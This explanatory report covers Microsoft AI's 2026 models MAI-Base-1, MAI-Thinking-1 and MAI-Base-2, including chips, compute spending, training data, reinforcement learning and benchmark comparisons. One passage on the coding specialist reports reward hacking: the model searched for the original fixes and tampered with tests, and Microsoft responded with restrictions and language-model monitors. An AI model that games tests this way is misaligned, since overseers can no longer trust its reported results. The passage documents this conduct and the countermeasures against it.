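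He also told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed only a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model. Le Monde Informatique describes the claim more carefully, saying that by Microsoft's measurements MAI-Base-2 needs between 4.2 and 12.3 times fewer operations to reach the same scores, depending on the test. The claim cannot refer to the total computation in the two training runs if he meant DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in Microsoft's published comparison. That model has 49 billion active parameters, fewer than MAI-Base-2, so DeepSeek would have needed to train it on almost 20 times as much text to use 12 times the computation.

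Such gains in efficiency matter because a developer with better methods can match a larger training run. Microsoft measured a 6.3- to 12.7-fold improvement over MAI-Base-1. By that measure, it would have needed between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match MAI-Base-2 with its older methods. OpenAI and the other leaders improve their methods too, so Microsoft cannot count on efficiency alone to make up for a smaller cluster.

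### What Maia 200 can and cannot do

Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 chip in January 2026, mainly for inference (running a finished model). A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory for each token, so fast memory is often more useful than fast arithmetic. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens at once, so it can do far more arithmetic with each parameter it fetches. It also has to store intermediate results and exchange parameter adjustments with thousands of other chips. Microsoft pretrained both of its 2026 base models on Nvidia chips.

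Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30 percent better performance per dollar than GB200 for running models, which would make the same number of tokens cost about 23 percent less. Suleyman says in his keynote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) that fitting MAI models to the chip brings a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt on top of the 30 percent.

One of the two figures measures cost and the other electricity, so they can't be multiplied to show that Maia 200 is 1.8 times as good. Microsoft AI's technical report gives a clearer version of the electricity claim. With the same power for each rack, Maia 200 generated over 40 percent more tokens from MAI-Thinking-1 than GB200 did. Microsoft made these measurements itself, on a model it had adapted to Maia 200.

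Maia 200 can still help with training in two ways. Each Copilot request that Microsoft moves to Maia frees some Nvidia capacity, which Microsoft can use for pretraining or rent out. The chip also suits the part of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its many attempts, because that work is inference. In the largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1, 4,096 chips generated attempts and only 768 updated the model. When Microsoft introduced Maia 200, it said the superintelligence team would use it for reinforcement learning.

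*Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) presented the next version of the Maia chip, Maia 300, in October 2026. Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main system for running its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). The new design uses one network both within and between groups of chips, so one group can process a user's prompt and pass its stored results to another group, which generates the answer.

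InfoQ adds that engineers have questioned Microsoft's main claim for Maia 300, which is about tokens per watt. This measure is hard to compare between chips because it depends on the model, the prompt length and how quickly each user gets an answer. A chip can usually produce more tokens per watt by serving many users at once, but each user then waits longer. The size of the order may matter more to Suleyman's team than the exact efficiency, because several gigawatts of Maia chips could take over much of Copilot's work from Nvidia chips in 2027.

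### Money, sites and the competition for chips

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). It spent $115.95 billion in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Ehsan. At the September quarter's rate, Microsoft would spend about $181 billion in a year, 56 percent more. The true increase may be smaller, because the two figures may define capital spending differently. Some figures for Microsoft include long leases on data centres, while others count only what it pays for property and equipment.

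A 16,000-chip cluster like the one that trained MAI-Base-2 would cost just under $1 billion, or about 2 percent of one quarter's spending. This assumes $60,000 per chip, including its share of the racks, network and building.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 mainly at a Microsoft-owned site in Phoenix, Arizona. The site had its own storage, so the cluster could save and reload checkpoints quickly. Large sites compete with their neighbours for water and electricity, and Microsoft has committed more than $50 million to public water systems in the area, including a water storage facility in the city of Goodyear.

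The company calls its group of largest new AI data centres Fairwater. It announced the first, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025 and a second, in Atlanta, two months later. A dedicated network links the two, so a single training job can use chips at both. Nadella has said the Wisconsin site alone will grow to two gigawatts. That would be enough power for dozens of clusters the size of MAI-Base-2's, so the size of Microsoft's future training runs will depend largely on how it divides its chips.

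Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 how the company prioritized its computing capacity. Microsoft first met demand for its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then supplied its research and development teams, and gave Azure customers the remainder. Azure's revenue had grown by 39 percent that quarter, and Hood said growth would have been over 40 percent if all the AI chips installed in the previous six months had gone to Azure.

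This reverses the earlier arrangement, in which Microsoft took computing power from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. But contracts limit how far Microsoft can favour its own teams. Microsoft reported that at the end of September 2026, commercial customers had signed up for $677 billion of business that it had yet to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier. According to Wheatley, Azure was growing by 48 percent, and its revenue reached $33.17 billion in the quarter despite delays at some outside providers. With so much demand, Microsoft could probably have rented out any chip it gives to its researchers.

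Microsoft gives up little income by using its chips for a single training run. Renting out the MAI-Base-2 cluster instead would have earned it about $58 million, at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the same quarter, more than 170 times as much.

A laboratory needs computing power for more than the final training run. Before it settled on MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI trained a series of smaller models to see which designs kept their advantage at larger sizes. It also trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or two-thirds as many as MAI-Base-1. Reinforcement learning and testing require additional computing power.

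These jobs also compete with one another inside the laboratory. If small experiments are scattered across many racks, a large run cannot get the complete racks it needs, even when enough chips are free in total. Microsoft AI therefore assigns each team preferred racks. Other teams can borrow them when they are idle, but the assigned team can take them back.

### A thousand times more

Lichtenberg reported that Suleyman said in December 2026 that future training runs using 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system". Suleyman didn't say when those runs would happen, and "today's computation" could mean Microsoft's own runs or the largest in the world.

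If he meant Microsoft's, the target would be about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations. Microsoft could not reach that just by buying more of the same chips. A 38-day run would take 16 million GB200s and about 30 gigawatts, as much power as 15 sites the size of the one planned for Wisconsin.

Several smaller improvements could multiply to the same total. If Microsoft used ten times as many chips, each ten times as fast, for three times as long, and the chips did useful work at 60 percent of their maximum speed instead of 20 percent, the run would be 900 times as large. A run of 114 days and a cluster of 160,000 chips are both plausible, but chips ten times as fast would probably take several generations to develop. Reaching 60 percent would also be difficult because faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

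The forecast is much easier to meet if Suleyman was also counting better methods. Microsoft used about 3.8 times as much computation to train MAI-Base-2 as MAI-Base-1 and, by its own measurements, made each operation 6.3 to 12.7 times as effective. Together, these gains are equivalent to using 24 to 48 times as much computation. Two more steps of that size would give an increase of about 600 to 2,300 times, whereas with more computation alone, Microsoft would need more than five steps like the last one to meet the forecast. But MAI-Base-1 was the first base model in its series, and later efficiency gains may well be harder to find.

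"Baked into the system" also suggests that the necessary spending and construction are already under way. Chip orders and data-centre projects do commit companies for years ahead, but much of their funding depends on customers such as OpenAI being able to pay. Even if the industry builds enough computing power for runs of that size, Suleyman's team can use it only if Microsoft keeps a large cluster for itself.

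## How was MAI-Thinking-1 built, and how well did it perform?

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers on 2 June 2026. It was the company's first reasoning model that was not built on another developer's model or trained on such a model's answers. In Microsoft's own tests, it roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, at competition mathematics and everyday requests, but was clearly worse at graduate-level science and at completing programming tasks on its own.

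### The design

The network processes text through 78 layers in sequence. In half of them, a gate selects 8 of 512 experts for each token. Each token uses only 1.6 percent of the experts but 3.5 percent of all the parameters, because the parts of the network without experts process every token.

In each layer, the model also uses information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. Comparing each token with every one before it takes a lot of computation in long texts, so Microsoft AI limited five of every six layers to the last 512 tokens. The remaining layers can use all the earlier text. The model can take in 256,000 tokens at once, or about 600 pages according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

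MAI-Thinking-1 reads and writes only text. Microsoft splits the text into tokens with a vocabulary that OpenAI published, because Microsoft's tools already worked with it. Microsoft's own vocabularies had done slightly better in tests.

### Testing ideas on small models

Microsoft AI calls its development process a "hill-climbing machine", after the optimisation method of making a change, keeping it if the result improves, and repeating. Training a trillion-parameter model to test every idea would be too expensive, so the researchers use a "scaling ladder", a series of models with the same proportions but different sizes, from 365 million to nearly 36 billion active parameters. If an idea improves several of the smaller models and the benefit doesn't shrink as the models get larger, the researchers add it to the standard design, which they then use as the baseline for testing the next idea.

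They judge most changes by log-perplexity, the average prediction penalty on a test text, where lower is better. First they train the standard design at several sizes and fit a curve to the results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the log-perplexity and C is the amount of computation. A and α describe how quickly log-perplexity falls as computation increases, and E is the limit it cannot fall below, however much computation is used. The researchers can use the curve to work out how much computation the standard design would need to match a new one. If the new design used 100 units and the standard one would need 130, the "efficiency gain" is 1.3.

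Many developers put experts in every layer, while Microsoft puts them in every other layer. When its researchers tried the more common layout, the best version needed about 3 percent less computation to reach the same result, but it ran more slowly on the chips. Microsoft kept its existing layout, which could have reached that result in 82 percent of the time. Between the first version Microsoft trained on GB200 chips and MAI-Base-1, changes to the model's design and training made each unit of computation 1.69 times as effective.

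### When the small models were wrong

Hill-climbing works only if researchers can learn from small models what will help large ones, and Microsoft AI describes a case in which they could not. For an earlier model, its researchers prepared two mixtures of training text, one that was about half code and another with much more science and mathematics. In tests on models with about 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture produced the model that better predicted science texts.

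The researchers then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens each time. The science-heavy model led at first, but about halfway through, the code-heavy model overtook it on the science texts and stayed ahead.

The researchers blamed two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. A small model could still learn a lot from them, but a larger model trained for longer would soon run out of new things to learn from them. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and do not report a run that tested it.

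By the rule of six, the two runs that revealed this reversal took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations together, nearly as many as the main pretraining of MAI-Base-1. Afterwards the researchers paid more attention to how quickly each mixture improved with scale, instead of relying on its score at one size. For MAI-Base-1 they trained the most promising mixtures again with about 2.8 times as much computation, and the best one still ranked first. The final run was probably a much larger increase in computation, so the check made another reversal less likely but could not rule it out.

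### What the base model learned from

More than half of MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion pretraining tokens were computer code:

| Type of text | Share of training tokens | Average number of times used |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web pages | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs from the web | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 |
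| Other text in languages besides English | 1.6% | 0.06 |

A figure below one in the last column means Microsoft had more text than it used. Good mathematical text was scarce, so the model trained on it more than five times on average. Microsoft allowed no source to appear more than eight times, because a model trained on the same text too often starts to memorise it.

The researchers deliberately emphasized code. When they compared mixtures, they gave code half of the overall score, science and mathematics 35 percent, and general knowledge only 10 percent. This weighting suits a company that wants to sell programming tools, but it may have reduced the model's general knowledge.

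After pretraining, Microsoft mid-trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens selected from the same data. The share of code hardly changed, at 55 percent, while science and mathematics rose from 21 to 35 percent. Microsoft also used this stage to increase the length of text the model could handle, from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and then 256,000. Training on very long texts is slow, but a model adapts to them quickly. In a smaller experiment, most of the improvement came within the first tenth of the final step, so Microsoft needed only 150 billion tokens for that step.

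Microsoft compared how well MAI-Base-1 and four base models that anyone can download predicted unpublished code, science, mathematics, and question-and-answer texts. MAI-Base-1 did better on all four kinds of text than Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters as MAI-Base-1, did better on all four, by 1 to 2 percent.

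That is a strong result for a first base model in the series, but Microsoft had an advantage because its researchers had used the same tests to choose the model's design and data, and because the code came from their own training software.

### Learning to reason by trial and error

MAI-Base-1 had never seen another model reason through a problem, so it had to learn how by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote up to 128 answers, and software or an AI judge gave each one a reward. The training software then compared every answer with the others in its group:

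advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times. It gets one answer right, which receives a reward of 1, and three wrong, which each receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

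If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Microsoft therefore dropped problems that the model solved in fewer than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of its attempts. To save computing power, Microsoft usually checked the first 16 answers before generating the full set.

Microsoft AI published some of the model's reasoning from early and late in this process. One problem was to find the sum of three values of k that gave a function a certain property. An early version guessed values from numbers in the question and answered 704. A later version worked out four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and tested each one. It ruled out 512, which broke one of the conditions, and added the other three to get the correct answer, 240.

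In this kind of training, one program generated the answers and another did the training, and tiny differences between their calculations sometimes built up until the model's performance suddenly collapsed. Going back to a recent checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps earlier. The researchers instead took about a million of the model's successful solutions and trained a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them. The copy regained most of the lost ability and could continue training from there. They used the same method to pass skills on to each new base model.

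### Three specialists and a merger

Microsoft trained three specialist models separately, so that its teams could work in parallel, and then combined them.

Microsoft trained the science specialist on more than 5 million problems, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and on programming contests. It took many of the problems from textbooks and academic papers. It rewrote most of the multiple-choice questions to require a full answer, because a model can guess the right letter and earn a reward for bad reasoning.

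For the coding specialist, Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) from the public code site GitHub. Filtering left 265,617 usable tasks from 94,044 projects. In each task, the model received a project as it was before a programmer fixed a problem, and a description of the problem. It could read and edit files and run commands. To earn the reward, it had to make previously failing hidden tests pass without breaking anything that already worked.

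The model cheated by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's saved history, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading. It also used other language models to watch for new ways of cheating, since a model can interfere with tests without editing the test files. Microsoft trained the same specialist on 130,000 invented tasks in more than 150 simulated systems for jobs such as travel booking.

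Helpfulness and safety are harder to score, because no program can test whether a reply is tactful. For the third specialist, Microsoft combined AI judges with a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. A reply that broke the safety rules got the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise. This mattered because the reward model was poor at assessing safety. In one audit, 87.8 percent of the replies that broke the rules got a score of at least three out of five from it.

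Microsoft merged the specialist models by training a single model on their answers. Science and contest programming supplied 56 percent of the examples but 89 percent of the tokens, because their solutions were longer. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. Microsoft kept some mathematics and code in this round because the model's reasoning otherwise slowly got worse.

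### Why Microsoft avoided distillation

Training one model on the specialists' answers is a form of distillation, but Microsoft's policy rules out only distilling other companies' models. Microsoft AI argues that a model trained to imitate another is tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations. It adds that developers cannot fully understand a model's behaviour unless they can account for what shaped it.

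The argument about understanding is stronger, because a distilled model can pick up habits that its developers cannot trace. Microsoft offers no direct evidence that imitation makes a model less adaptable, which would have required training a second version of MAI-Thinking-1 on a rival's answers and comparing the two. Phi-4's wins over GPT-4 also suggest that imitation does not always limit a model.

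Microsoft admits that distillation is faster. A few hundred thousand worked solutions from a stronger model would have given MAI-Base-1 a starting point for reasoning. Without them, Microsoft had to run thousands of steps of reinforcement learning and recover from several collapses, but its team learned how to produce reasoning without a teacher model.

The policy allows the use of other companies' models as tools. Suleyman told Decoder that Microsoft avoided material connected with Chinese models, yet Microsoft AI used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find near-duplicate documents and help sort web pages. It used a larger Qwen model to score pages about programming. These models generated none of the training text, but they influenced which text MAI-Base-1 was trained on.

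Microsoft also tried to keep text written by language models out of pretraining, but some probably got through its filters. The data includes web pages up to September 2025 and GitHub code up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants, and AI-written code is hard to recognise. Microsoft did not apply this restriction to later training stages, and used language models to generate many of the practice tasks for them.

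### How clean was the data?

An earlier version of Microsoft's announcement described the training data as "clean and commercially licensed". The version Microsoft AI updated in August describes it as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade", without mentioning licences. The new wording is easier to defend. Books and journals, which Microsoft obtained from publishers and other providers, made up only 3.1 percent of the tokens. Other categories may also contain licensed text, but Microsoft does not publish a full list of its sources.

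Much of the rest came from the open web. Microsoft's own crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages. After removing unsuitable pages, duplicates and poor writing, Microsoft kept about 4.6 billion of them as general English text. It also took pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Common Crawl's terms grant no rights to the pages it stores. The article objects that Microsoft set out to use fully attributable data "but still drew heavily on the web", though it adds that everyone else does too.

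Microsoft's crawler obeyed the instructions that website owners can leave for crawlers, and it excluded sites known for piracy. It is fair to call the data "clean" because Microsoft filtered it thoroughly and can trace it to a source, but that does not mean every author gave permission.

### Results on standard tests

Microsoft ran the tests of MAI-Thinking-1 itself and took its rivals' scores from their own publications. All the figures are percentages, and a dash means that Microsoft found no official score:

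| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder fixes) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
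| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students with 30 problems a year, so MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet on the 2025 problems is less than half a problem. All the models with a published score were close to the maximum, so the test is now too easy to separate good models from the best. Microsoft reports a lower AIME 2025 score of 95.9 percent on another page, possibly for a different version or setting.

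In its publicity, Microsoft stressed that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6, then a much more capable model overall, on SWE-Bench Pro, where their scores differed by about 4 tasks out of 731. But Opus was 7 points ahead on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft ignored Terminal-Bench's time limits when it tested its own model, which can only have helped the model's score. Microsoft said the score was low because it had not trained the model on tasks of that kind.

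Microsoft also described MAI-Thinking-1 as one of the strongest models in its "weight class", but Kimi K2.6 beat it on all seven tests for which Microsoft lists both scores. The Kimi K2 base model is almost the same size as MAI-Base-1, with 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion, and MAI-Base-1 had predicted text better. If K2.6 started from a similar base, Microsoft's weakness was probably in post-training, where it had less experience and had chosen not to use a stronger model as a teacher.

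Microsoft ran another set of tests on both MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6, which makes the comparison fairer. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69 to Sonnet's 50 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. It was slightly behind on most tests of knowledge, medicine and the use of software tools, and scored 90 to Sonnet's 96 on reasoning over long inputs.

Microsoft AI left one long-text test, MRCR, out of its main results after MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60 percent, compared with 95 percent for the best models. The company published the score but explained that the test was easy to train for, since a much smaller model had passed 90 percent after training on 1,000 similar examples. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to other tests, including some on which MAI-Thinking-1 did better.

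### What people preferred

Microsoft also hired raters through Surge AI, a data company, to compare replies to 1,276 requests without knowing which model had written each reply. The requests were all in English and covered tasks such as answering questions, brainstorming and writing. None required software tools.

| Opponent | MAI-Thinking-1 won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
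| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% |

Microsoft announced that people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet, but the margin was narrow. If the two models were equally good and each request got one rating, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven. Raters also recorded how strongly they preferred a reply, and MAI-Thinking-1 led by 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with a margin of error of 0.06. Microsoft elsewhere describes the result as parity with Sonnet, which is a better summary.

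The raters liked MAI-Thinking-1's concision and tone but found it no more accurate or complete than Sonnet. The test probably favored MAI-Thinking-1, because some of the requests came from records of Microsoft's consumer Copilot, and Microsoft had used similar records to train the model's style.

### Outside tests and newer rivals

Outsiders had little chance to check these results at first, because only selected customers could use the model. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation. Microsoft opened the model to the public for testing on 12 August, ten weeks after announcing it. All the scores and human comparisons above come from tests that Microsoft ran or paid for, so they are weaker evidence than an independent firm's ranking would be.

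The strongest models that Microsoft compared with MAI-Thinking-1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were out of date before the launch. Competing models were improving quickly on the Intelligence Index, an independent ranking by Artificial Analysis that combines several tests into one score. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points when that version of the index was introduced. By 31 May 2026, two days before Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, Claude Opus 4.8 led the same version with 61 and GPT-5.5 had 60, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*.

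Newer models have since replaced both leaders. In Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft Azure*, a later ranking of the 74 models on Microsoft's cloud, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 59 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 55. These scores can't be compared with the higher ones from May because Artificial Analysis has moved to version 5 of the index, which uses a different set of tests. Sonnet 5.5, the successor to the model that MAI-Thinking-1 roughly equalled in June, is only four points behind the leader.

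## What is MAI-Base-2, and how does it compare with OpenAI's base models?

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October 2026 as the base model for its next generation of language models. On OpenAI's test of code prediction, it scored close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI's newest models score better. By early December, no product was known to use MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft had not released a reasoning model built on it.

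### A larger model that also learns from images

MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as MAI-Base-1, and uses 80 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 30 GB200 chips. Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft put part of the gain from its better training methods into a bigger model, rather than using all of it to match the old model for less money. Running a model this big for routine Excel requests is expensive. Microsoft could still train smaller models on MAI-Base-2's answers, because its policy against distillation covers only other companies' models.

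Microsoft pretrained the model on about 50 trillion tokens, 18 percent of which were image-related. MAI-Thinking-1 reads only text, so customers need another model for questions about photographs or scanned invoices.

A common way to give a language model a picture is to cut it into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers that the network can process like a text token. A picture 448 pixels wide and high, cut into 14-pixel squares, takes up 1,024 places in the sequence. The model learns to connect pictures with text through the ordinary penalty for bad predictions. For example, if a bar chart of monthly sales in the training data is followed by the words "Sales were highest in May", the model can predict "May" reliably only by using the chart, because the preceding words don't reveal the month.

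Developers can also pretrain a model on text alone and attach an image-reading network afterwards. This is cheaper if they already have a good text model. But the model will have learned about objects, distances and page layouts only from descriptions, and heavy training on pictures at that stage can make it worse at handling text. If pictures are included from the start, the same parameters learn from both pictures and text.

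This matters for Suleyman's goal because it brings Microsoft closer to a single model that handles several kinds of data. But a model that can interpret images cannot necessarily generate them, and Microsoft AI still lists separate models for image generation, speech generation and transcription.

### What Microsoft changed in the training

Microsoft put experts in only every other layer of MAI-Base-1 because a version with experts in every layer ran more slowly on its chips. For MAI-Base-2, it made the expert layers faster and used them in every layer.

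These layers are slow partly because the gate distributes tokens unevenly. Suppose four chips hold different experts and have to process 4,000 tokens between them. If each gets 1,000, they finish together. If one gets 1,600 and the others get 800 each, three chips spend half their time waiting for the fourth, and only 62.5 percent of the total chip time is useful.

Microsoft changed how it managed memory and divided work between the model's experts to waste less of its chips' capacity. In the expert layers, the share of capacity doing useful work rose from 24 to 35 percent, so the same calculation there takes about 31 percent less time.

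Microsoft also switched to a different optimiser, Muon. The optimiser is the part of the training software that decides how much to change each parameter after a batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the change for each parameter separately, based on the size of that parameter's recent adjustments, whereas Muon treats a whole grid of parameters together. A few strong patterns usually dominate the adjustments to a grid. Muon rescales the patterns so that the weaker ones count about as much, so the model can learn less common features of the data sooner.

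Muon needs the complete grid, which in a large model is spread over many chips, so Microsoft had to adapt Muon to limit the data sent between them. The effort can be worthwhile. Moonshot, which trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same result.

Better data filtering also contributed to the improvement. By the rule of six, training MAI-Base-2 on one token takes about 480 billion operations, whether or not the token improves the model. A duplicate page takes as much computation as a new one of the same length, so removing it frees that computation for something more useful.

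Microsoft measured a 6.3- to 12.7-fold improvement in efficiency over MAI-Base-1 from all the changes combined. If that figure counts operations rather than hours, it excludes the gains from better use of chips. The new layout was worth only about 3 percent in the earlier test. If Muon halved the computation, as it did for Moonshot, better data and other design changes would still have to account for a factor of three to six.

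### What the comparison with DeepSeek measures

Microsoft's most prominent claim is that MAI-Base-2 needs 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer operations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base to reach the same scores. The figure is a range because Microsoft's methods had a larger advantage on some tests than on others.

Microsoft AI normally estimates such gains by fitting a curve to its test models and using it to calculate how much computation its own methods would need to match a rival's score. A headline figure of 12 times less computation therefore describes a hypothetical smaller model. For comparison, the American start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the same DeepSeek model with about 50 times fewer operations, using roughly half as many as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six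 gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Half of that, multiplied by 50, is about 8 × 10²⁴ for the DeepSeek model.

Microsoft's methods could then have matched DeepSeek with between 6.5 × 10²³ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. But the full training run for MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵, three times as many as DeepSeek's. Microsoft used its efficiency to get a better model rather than to reduce compute.

In Microsoft's own tests, MAI-Base-2 beat every open-weight model it was compared with on text that Microsoft had kept out of training. Those models included DeepSeek's, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. This is an improvement on MAI-Base-1, which was 1 to 2 percent worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on all four kinds of text in Microsoft's earlier comparison.

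Magic's claim of a 50-fold gain suggests that Microsoft's methods may not be unusually efficient. Magic says that it then spent about $4 million on a run with ten times as much computation, and that the resulting model beat all the publicly available base models on tests of text prediction. But the companies used different tests, and Microsoft has shown that its methods work in a run about 15 times the size of Magic's larger one. An advantage in a small run can shrink in a large one, as Microsoft's researchers found with their science-heavy data.

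### How log-perplexity works

Microsoft compares its models with OpenAI's using log-perplexity, the average prediction penalty per token on a test text. Each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

Take the line of code "return total / count". The model sees "return" and has to predict the next three tokens:

| Correct token | Model A's probability | Penalty | Model B's probability | Penalty |
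|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| / | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| count | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.842 | | 0.768 |

Model B has the lower score, so it is the better predictor. The models differ only on the last token, where B gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability.

The averages can be compared because both models split the same text into the same tokens. If another model split the text into four tokens and gave the whole text the same probability as model A did, its total penalty would still be 2.526, but dividing by four would give a log-perplexity of 0.631. It would appear much better than A even though it had predicted the text no better.

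One solution is to divide by the length of the text instead. Model A's total penalty equals 3.64 bits, and the text it had to predict is 14 bytes long, including spaces, so it scores 0.26 bits per byte no matter how the text is split. Microsoft AI used bits per byte when it compared MAI-Base-1 with other companies' base models.

The other solution is for everyone to use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Microsoft adopted a vocabulary published by OpenAI for MAI-Base-1. If it kept that vocabulary for MAI-Base-2, it can compare the model's log-perplexity directly with that of OpenAI models that use it.

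The test text has to be the same too, because some text is much easier to predict. Any competent model will have a lower log-perplexity on a program full of standard commands than on a poem. Even a shared test is unfair if one model has already trained on that text. OpenAI kept its test code out of its own training data, but the comparison is fair only if Microsoft also didn't collect the same code elsewhere.

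### Better than OpenAI's model, or about as good?

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told a staff meeting that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computation. 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), citing Business Insider, gives the OpenAI base model's code name as "Spud". Microsoft had compared the two models privately, using confidential technical information about OpenAI's models, and Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 did better in tests of how well an AI understands and predicts patterns in information.

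Nobody outside the two companies could check this, because Suleyman did not give staff a score that outsiders could compare with anything, and OpenAI had not yet published its results.

OpenAI did so on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. He described pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it could not predict. In his view, most other methods in AI use the intelligence that pretraining creates.

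Suleyman replied the same day with a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the model, which he called MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set. He said this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The article also gives approximate scores for some of OpenAI's models. The last column below converts each score into the probability that would produce it if a model gave every correct token the same probability:

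| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40.3% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44.1% |
| OpenAI's newest | Below 0.8 | More than 44.9% |

The November claim, "in the same ballpark," is weaker than the October one. If MAI-Base-2 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol's base model on OpenAI's own test, Suleyman would have had good reason to say so. Both claims can still be true, because OpenAI's published test covers only code, while Microsoft's private comparison may have included other subjects. The November claim is better supported because it is based on a numerical result from a test Microsoft did not choose. It is reasonable to treat the two base models as roughly equal, at least on code.

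Testing on code also favours Microsoft, because code made up more than half of MAI-Base-1's training text. A test on history or medicine might give a different result.

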